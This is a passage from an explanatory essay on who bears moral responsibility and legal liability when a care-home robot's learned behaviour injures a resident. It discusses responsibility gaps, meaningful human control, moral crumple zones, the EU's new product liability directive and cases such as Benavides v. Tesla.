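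| Active responsibility: preventing harm and promoting shared values | The manager assumes that the maker checks the robot in her building | Duties continue after the sale, and perhaps nobody has taken them on |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created responsibility gaps. Companies and bureaucracies have long divided decisions among so many people that no individual is clearly to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Learning makes a machine's behaviour less predictable, and the opacity of learned models makes that behaviour harder to explain.

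Adaptation widens the culpability gap most directly, because it weakens foresight and control. It probably has the least effect on public accountability, which outsourcing and commercial secrecy hinder even if the software never changes.

The gap in active responsibility has two sources. Some people don't realise that they have a duty, like the manager who assumes that the maker is checking. Others know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like a carer who should report odd movements but is busy serving breakfast. This gap may matter most in practice, since closing it can prevent the harm. Closing it would also narrow the culpability gap. If the home gives someone the job of reviewing learned routes every month, with the time and tools to do it, failing to do so is an ordinary fault for which that person can deserve blame.

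### Denying the gap or accepting it

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can extend to new technological entities. Matthias, by contrast, takes the conditions for responsibility as given and asks whether anyone meets them.

Practices of responsibility do develop. After one collision at the lounge corner, the home and the maker might agree that the maker will review learned routes, and after a second collision everyone would know whom to ask. This helps less with the first collision, which happened before anyone had agreed to anything. Extending responsibility to the robot itself would help even less, because although staff can correct it or switch it off, the injured resident's family would still have nobody who could explain what happened or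 make amends.

*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, takes the more moderate view that AI doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. He argues that some gaps are welcome because, when every option involves a serious moral loss, letting a machine choose can relieve people of a heavy burden. His argument might apply to a robot that had to choose which of two fallen residents to help, but it doesn't justify accepting a gap after the lounge collision, which involved no such choice.

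### Responsibility for deploying a robot that learns

Somebody decided to put a learning robot among frail people, even if nobody controlled the behaviour it learned. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate issue. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give it more weight, arguing that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road if she knew that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour. They consider blaming the developers more controversial, because developers have less power over such decisions.

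But deploying the robot may have been a reasonable decision. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared such cases to a bridge that collapses even though everyone took proper care. They argued that society can accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that AI does not yet have a settled standard of proper care like the one engineers have for bridges. They also worry that "as low as technology allows" lets technical experts decide whether the risk is low enough, and that these experts may honestly conclude they did enough when the public would disagree.

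Blaming people for the decision to deploy also means blaming them equally whether or not an accident follows. Suppose the managers of two care homes lease the same robot equally carefully, and a resident breaks her hip in only one of the homes. The managers made the same decision, so they deserve the same blame for it. Yet most people would probably think that the manager of the home with the accident owes the resident's family something that the other manager doesn't.

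### Tracking and tracing

The principle of meaningful human control emerged in the debate about autonomous weapons and holds that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns this principle into two conditions that also apply to civilian machines, and it counts the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system.

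- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it may do, and can also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for it.

They explain tracking with image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, the care-home robot might stay out of bedrooms at night because the lights are off, not because the residents haven't agreed to a visit. It would then go in when somebody left a lamp on. Retraining could introduce such a shortcut without changing any test result, so someone has to check tracking again after each release, with tests that separate the two explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a system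 can remain under meaningful control if it reprograms itself in ways that may not demonstrably follow people's reasons.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) adds that reasons don't always favour a single action. A resident's need to drink is a reason to wake her for tea, but her need for rest is a reason to let her sleep. If the robot used to wake her and now lets her sleep, both behaviours may be defensible, and the change alone doesn't show whether tracking has failed.

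Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems involving many people, and require a single person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is a responsibility gap because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

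Kozlovski points out that the theory deliberately leaves open what counts as understanding a system. Understanding might mean knowing how the system typically behaves or how it works inside. For a robot that changes every month, even knowledge of its typical behaviour soon goes out of date.

### Three small changes by three people

Tracing is hardest when harm results from several changes that were each harmless. Suppose the care-home robot can first see a person stepping out of the lounge from 60 centimetres away. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier for the safety layer, it needs 30 centimetres to stop from 0.6 metres per second. Three people then change it:

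| Change | Robot first sees the person at | Distance it needs to stop | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| The manager raises its speed to 0.8 metres per second | 60 cm | 48 cm | 12 cm |
| An engineer's retraining brings its path closer to the inside of the bend | 50 cm | 48 cm | 2 cm |
| A carer teaches it to keep nearer the wall | 45 cm | 48 cm | None; it is 3 cm short |

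The robot hits the resident at about 0.25 metres per second, which could unbalance someone with a walking frame. Any two of the changes would have left the robot room to stop.

The manager accepts responsibility for the residents' safety but doesn't know that the robot's path has changed. The engineer knows about the new path but not the new speed, and thinks the home is responsible for its own settings. The carer knows about neither change. As with the programmers and commanders, nobody meets the whole tracing condition.

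Responsibility might still lie with whoever at the maker let three parties alter the robot without anyone checking the combined result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them meet their obligations. A robot that doesn't show the manager how its path has changed fails that standard. But if the designers never considered combined changes, they too may have lacked the understanding that responsibility requires.

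A home can restore tracing by having one person test the robot after each change. Twelve changes can combine in more than 4,000 ways, but she only needs to test the combination in use, and a short test at the lounge corner would have revealed this fault. A maker with a hundred homes would have a hundred different robots to test, so the tester probably has to work at the home. She would also need training and the authority to stop the robot. Kozlovski notes that naming someone arbitrarily doesn't satisfy the tracing condition if she can't act on her responsibility.

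### The moral crumple zone

If nobody has that role, people may blame the carer, who was nearest and changed the robot last. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. The two junior pilots also had little practice at flying by hand, because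 they had spent years monitoring an autopilot.

Certification contributed to this pattern. According to Elish, an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed, because the certificate doesn't cover how the two work together. A care-home robot could have the same problem if its approval depended on staff supervision. ARC, for example, would allow a robot that learns from its fleet to work under supervision. The morning after an update, a carer trained on version 4.2 might be supervising version 4.3 without knowing what to watch for.

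Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch the road, but other people's decisions had also made the crash possible.

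Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public learned that its software was at fault. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way to see the malfunction and because the press reports followed months of inquiry. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern of blaming operators, so they don't show how common it is, but experiments on shared control of cars found a similar tendency to blame people more than software. The Therac-25 case suggests that a careful investigation can protect a carer, provided the robot's records show who changed what.

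### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver owes the family an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. This differs from strict liability in law because she owes an answer rather than compensation or punishment.

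One of Kiener's examples closely resembles the collision at the lounge. An engineer's software speeds a car up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Either choice alone would be harmless, but together they cause a crash, and both people have to answer for it. A smaller contribution may weaken the obligation but doesn't remove it.

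By this standard, the manager, the engineer and the carer all owe the injured resident an answer, because each contributed to her injury and had a duty to protect her. A resident who had taught the robot to keep near the wall would probably owe none, because guarding against collisions wasn't her job. The same limit would excuse carers in other homes whose recordings were used in the retraining.

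Kiener's account also covers the woman who was afraid to leave her room. Nobody foresaw that harm, but the home had a duty not to distress her. But Kiener defines responsibility as having to answer for a harm, not as deserving blame, so his conclusion is compatible with Matthias's claim that nobody is to blame. The family might also receive three sincere apologies and still not know who will fix the robot. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is hard to handle in practice.

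Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest a way to choose among them. Writing about opaque AI in health care, they argue that responsibility gaps are real and that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm, even where they aren't strictly to blame. A maker and a care home could agree in the lease who will answer for learned behaviour. But the weaker party may be pressured into volunteering, and a carer who signs for the robot at the start of each shift could become the crumple zone, taking the blame for behaviour they had little control over.

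### Where the positions divide

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that find it worrying. The worried divide again over whether anyone can close it. Applied to the collision at the lounge, the main positions are:

| Position | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is to blame for an act that nobody could predict or control |
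| Tigard | There is no gap, because practices of responsibility can adapt |
| Simpson and Müller | An accident without a culprit is acceptable if the risk was low enough and fair to each person |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | There is a gap if no single person had the necessary understanding, but better design and training could have prevented it |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent such harm must answer for it |

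The central disagreement is over what a person must have foreseen and controlled to be responsible for a robot's learned behaviour. If she must have been able to predict and prevent the particular act, there will be a responsibility gap: nobody will be responsible for many unexpected learned acts, however careful the maker is. If it is enough that she had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, the gap is limited to harms that nobody had a duty to prevent. More data about robots can't settle which standard is right. Under the second standard, makers and care homes can narrow the gap by deciding who has which duties before the robot starts to learn.

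## Legal liability for harm caused by adapted behaviour

A court can order somebody to compensate an injured resident even if nobody deserves blame. Compensation pays for the resident's hip operation and gives makers and care homes a financial reason to prevent further accidents, though it doesn't close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Courts mainly use two kinds of liability rule, and both are poorly suited to cases where a robot acquired the harmful behaviour after it was sold.

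Under fault liability, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused her injury. If the dangerous behaviour didn't exist when the maker sold the robot, the sale may not have been careless. She then has to prove that someone was careless after the sale, perhaps in how the maker tested a release or how the home supervised the robot. The defendants usually hold the records.

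Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't need to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But the EU's 1985 rules judge a product by the safety people could expect when the maker put it into circulation, and the maker escapes liability if the defect probably arose later. This is reasonable for a product that doesn't change its own behaviour, such as a kettle, but the best defence for the maker of a robot that learns is to show that it learned the dangerous behaviour after delivery.

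### What the new EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording covered products sold "after 9 December" and left the old rules in place for those sold before that date, so neither covered products sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Older robots generally stay under the 1985 rules, so for some years two residents injured by the same software version could have different rights, depending on when each home received its robot.

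The new Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. An online service that the robot needs in order to work counts as a component if the robot's maker controls it. If the care-home robot's maker plans routes on its own servers, a fault there can make the robot defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of its intended users. A robot for people with walking frames therefore has to meet a higher standard than one for a warehouse. One of the law's recitals, which explain its purpose, adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This wording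 is stronger than that of the article defining defectiveness, which makes learning only one factor among several. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by printing "may learn unexpected habits" in the manual, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

The most important change for adaptive systems is that manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. A product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still send it updates. During that period, proving that a defect arose after the sale is no defence if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The care-home robot's maker sends a release every month, so it has almost certainly lost this defence.

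The maker has probably also lost the defence for habits that residents teach the robot, because the recitals mention machine-learning algorithms alongside updates. The maker could argue that a taught habit is the user's data and not part of its software, but it designed the software that accepts such lessons. If it gave up the ability to send updates, it might regain the defence for habits learned afterwards. The injured person could then argue that the robot was defective from the start because its design allowed dangerous learning.

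The maker still has a defence against liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in the maker's control. What the maker itself knew doesn't matter. This defence would fail for the collision at the lounge corner, because a short test there would have revealed the danger. It is more plausible in the case of the woman with dementia who stopped leaving her room because the robot waited in her doorway. She could claim only if a doctor certified recognised damage to her psychological health, since fear alone isn't enough.

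Someone other than the original maker can become liable as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside that maker's control and then supply it or put it into service. Product safety law mostly decides which changes count as substantial. If the home picks a speed from the maker's menu, the maker has authorised the change, so this rule shouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the home bypasses the speed limit, because the definition of control includes the mere ability to send updates. On a broad reading, almost anything done to a connected robot is within the maker's control.

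### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each member state must pass its own law to give people these rights by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming for adoption in the autumn, so the number of finished states has probably risen since. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, so Austria is likely to be late.

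If a state is late in transposing the Directive, a resident there generally can't rely on it in a claim against a private company. The national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the resident may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither protects her as well as the new law would.

Even if countries implement the Directive on time, their laws will differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany mostly keeps it. Someone harmed by such a defect would therefore have a better chance of winning a claim in Finland than in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier for claimants to use one of the presumptions that help them, which the Directive may not allow.

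The Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against a care home that only uses the robot still depends on fault under national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

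Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't help an injured person much, because it sets duties for companies and gives victims no right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system. The loss of the proposal matters less for claims against the robot's maker, because the new product rules already make those easier.

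### The collision at the lounge corner

Suppose a home receives its robot in February 2027, in a country that has transposed the Directive. Later, the manager raises the robot's speed within the range the maker allows, an update moves its path closer to the inside of the bend, and a resident teaches it to keep nearer the wall. Another resident steps out of the lounge, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her hip. With the distances assumed earlier, it first detected her at 45 centimetres but needed 48 to stop.

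She could bring a claim against any of the three:

| Defendant | What she has to prove | Likely defence | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The robot was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect | Sensor recording of the collision, software versions, taught habits |
| The home | It set the speed carelessly or failed to supervise the robot, and this caused her injury | The maker permitted the speed and never mentioned the new path | Settings log, notices from the maker, staff training records |
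| The resident who taught the habit | He acted carelessly, and this caused her injury | The robot accepted the lesson without any warning | Record of the lesson and of what the screen displayed |

Her claim against the maker is the strongest, because the Directive helps her obtain evidence. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a witness's account and the date of the update, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form she can understand. The maker can ask the court to protect trade secrets, which may limit who sees the material.

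The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker doesn't disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.

She could probably use the presumption that applies when a product breaks safety rules. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to prevent hazardous changes to a robot's settings and rules, including during learning, and three changes to this robot together caused a collision. The same would apply if the robot lacked a log that the law requires.

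If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case because of the technology, she has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The recitals give explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions with evidence.

The sensor recording would be the best evidence of the cause. Engineers could replay it with one change undone at a time:

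| Change undone | Distance at which the robot first sees her | Distance it needs to stop | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home's speed setting | 45 cm | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| The maker's update | 55 cm | 48 cm | 7 cm |
| The resident's habit | 50 cm | 48 cm | 2 cm |

Undoing any one of them would have prevented the collision, so all three were causes. Under the European Union's Directive, another person's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim, so she could recover the full amount from the maker. The maker could then try to get some of it back from the home under national law.

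If the resident had taught the robot the habit herself, a court could reduce her compensation only if she had been at fault. Using the teaching feature as the maker intended would be unlikely to count as fault. The maker also could not rely on a clause in the lease that makes the home responsible for learned behaviour. Such a clause can determine who ultimately pays, but it can't limit the resident's claim.

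In a narrower corridor, two of the changes might have been enough to injure her. The claims would then depend on which change was missing.

| Change that never happened | Claim against the maker | Claim against the home |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's update | Still good, because the maker supplied the learning software and permitted the speed | Stronger, because staff could have known about both remaining changes |
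| The home's speed setting | Strongest, because the update and the learning software both came from the maker | Weak, unless staff had ignored signs of trouble |
| The resident's habit | Strong, and nobody has to argue about who controls taught behaviour | About the same, because it still depends on the speed and supervision |

Who pays would change little if the resident were not part of the case. It would change more without the home's setting, because the home could then be liable only for poor supervision. The maker is the main defendant in every version, because it supplied the robot and kept the ability to change it.

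### Contributors who can each point to another

In the collision just described, each change was necessary. The argument becomes harder if the robot normally first sees a person at 52 centimetres instead of 60. At the higher speed it still needs 48 centimetres to stop. The update alone reduces the distance at which it sees her to 42 centimetres, and the habit alone reduces it to 47, so either would cause a collision. The maker can truthfully say that she would have been hurt even without its update, and the resident can say the same about his lesson.

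The Directive doesn't define causation, so national courts must decide how to treat two causes that were each sufficient to produce the harm. Many legal systems count both, although the rules vary. The maker's argument is also weaker than it looks, because the injured woman is suing over a defective robot, not only a defective update, and the robot includes the software that turned the lesson into a dangerous path.

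### Recordings from other homes

The maker may have trained the update on recordings from a hundred homes, including some where residents cross the corridor more slowly. The homes probably aren't liable as manufacturers, because information isn't a product under the Directive, and the maker chose the recordings and trained the model.

The injured woman has to prove that the robot was unsafe, but not how it became unsafe, so she does not need to identify the recording that changed its path. If the court did have to examine the training data, other residents' privacy would be a reason to restrict what the maker disclosed, and she might receive test results or summaries instead of video from their bedrooms.

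Fleet learning may also make her claim easier to prove. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. If a court had found that version 4.3 took corners too tightly in one home, residents of other homes could use that finding. The maker would reply that their robots had different settings and habits. This would be a good answer if the first robot's own settings or habits had caused the accident, but not if the fault was in the shared model.

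### Versions and recordings that no longer exist

Replaying a collision requires the software version that was running at the time, which the maker may have lawfully deleted. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation need not include copies of old versions, and the maker can delete data on safety-related decisions after a year. But an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to hold liable.

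Suppose an injured woman's family learns after 18 months that the robot's path had changed. A court can only order the maker to disclose evidence it still has. If the maker deleted its other records when the law allowed, that may not count as a failure to disclose, and the court wouldn't have to presume a defect for that reason. She could still argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but she would need evidence that a defect was likely. A carer's note that the robot had started brushing the door frame could then be more useful for showing this than anything in the maker's files.

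The overall time limit is another problem. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, and ordinary updates don't restart that period. If a home received its robot in February 2027 and an update in January 2037 made it dangerous, a resident injured two months later could be too late to claim. She might argue that the new software was a separate product or a substantial modification, either of which would start a new ten-year period. Few robots may last that long, but a maker that keeps updating old machines shouldn't escape liability because of their age.

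### Changes that someone planned and approved

An approved update can still make a robot defective. The Directive protects a maker if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but approval permits a change without requiring it. If a maker followed an approved retraining plan and the new version injured someone, the approval would be evidence of care but wouldn't excuse the maker from liability.

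In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. Devices approved by comparison with an earlier one generally don't have this protection. A maker that followed a predetermined change control plan for a fully approved device would probably argue that *Riegel* covered the updates too. If courts agreed, this would be hard on patients, because the FDA would have approved the method for producing updates without seeing the one that hurt them.

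A planned change can also cause harm without making any single product clearly defective. In CERRE's hospital example, a more accurate risk score led another vendor's monitor to raise its alarm too late for an elderly man. Courts must consider how other products can foreseeably affect a device, so the man's family could argue that the monitor was defective because it relied on scores that its vendor knew might change. If that argument failed, they would have to show that the hospital combined the systems carelessly.

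### The United Kingdom and the United States

For self-driving cars, the UK avoids most of these arguments by making an insurer pay first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement for vehicles the government authorises.

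Under the 2018 Act, an insurer may refuse to cover an owner's own injuries if the owner made software changes that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. Other victims still get compensation, and the insurer may be able to recover it from the owner.

If similar rules covered care homes, the injured woman would receive compensation while the maker, the home and their insurers argued about the three changes. But the UK scheme depends on compulsory motor insurance and applies to road vehicles. A claim over an indoor robot would fall under ordinary negligence law or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old rules.

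US product liability is mostly state law. In August 2025, a federal jury applying Florida law ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he drove a Model S through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour in 2019. He had been looking for his dropped phone. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

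Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge had let the main design claims go to trial, in the first case where the victim was a third party. The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, which owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing liability this way is less generous to victims than the EU rule. If a Florida jury assigned a third of the fault each to the robot's maker, the home and the resident, the woman with the broken hip could collect only a third of her compensation from the maker.

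In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry dates from 9 July.

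The case against Tesla is about the car's design, not behaviour it learned after sale. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these safeguards weren't standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury happened.

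That rule is hard to apply to a product that receives new software every month. If the care-home robot left the factory in 2027 and an update in 2030 made it dangerous, a Florida court would have to decide whether 2027 or 2030 was the time of manufacture. The EU rule is clearer, because the maker remains responsible for as long as it controls the software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. This could happen if juries punished every company that had added one safeguard but not another. The warning is a weaker argument against liability for an update that removed protection the product already had.

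Another Florida case suggests that modifying a product doesn't automatically free its original maker from liability. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

*Benavides* also shows how much a case can depend on records. Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury saw recovered data showing that Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple. Tesla has called this evidence prejudicial. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it didn't have the data, and that an expert working for the victims retrieved it from the car's computer. The family of an injured care-home resident might not be able to afford such an expert.

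### Longer logs, insurance and compensation funds

The law could require makers to keep every released software version, and snapshots of what each robot had learned, until the time limit for claims has passed. Ten years of monthly releases would produce 120 versions. At 20 gigabytes each, an invented but plausible figure, they would take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Storage is therefore not a good reason to delete old software. The maker would also have to preserve a way to run it, such as a simulator or a spare robot, which could cost much more than storage.

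Keeping all of a robot's sensor recordings is harder to justify. A robot that recorded four gigabytes an hour for 20 hours a day would produce about 29 terabytes a year, much of it showing residents in their home. Keeping only the minutes around a collision or sudden stop would protect their privacy better. But if a resident fell while avoiding the robot, it wouldn't save the recording unless its software or a carer noticed the fall. A button that lets staff save the recording after any fall would help, if the robot keeps the last few hours in temporary storage. An independent body should hold a copy of all saved recordings, because the maker and the care home could both have reasons to get rid of them.

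Compulsory insurance would protect a resident if a small maker went bankrupt. If the rules also required the insurer to pay first, she would be spared the dispute over causes. The European Union's Directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance, but the Commission must report on the availability of such insurance by December 2030.

Insurers would have trouble pricing cover for a robot that changes every month. In the earlier example, a hundred robots have 73 collisions a year. If one collision in ten causes an injury costing €20,000, the expected cost is €146,000 a year, or €1,460 per robot before the insurer's own costs. If an update doubled the collision rate, the insurer would expect about 1.2 injuries in the following month instead of 0.6. There would still be a 30% chance of no injuries that month, so an insurer relying on claims alone would detect the faulty update too slowly. It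 would need collision and near-miss data from every home, and even then a faulty update could produce claims across the whole fleet at once.

A compensation fund could help victims when nobody is liable, for instance because the maker proves that a defect was undiscoverable. Under the Directive, member states may use existing schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, for victims who can't get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. One precedent is a US fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that has compensated people injured by certain vaccines since 1988.

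The main objection to a fund is that it weakens makers' incentive to be careful, especially if every maker pays the same amount per robot. Charging makers with worse records more would reduce this problem, but it could also encourage them to report fewer incidents. A fund would be easier to defend as a last resort, after claims against the maker and its insurer have failed, than as a replacement for liability. The fund should also have access to the robot's logs, because otherwise it could pay for the woman's broken hip without anyone finding out that the robot still takes the corner too closely.
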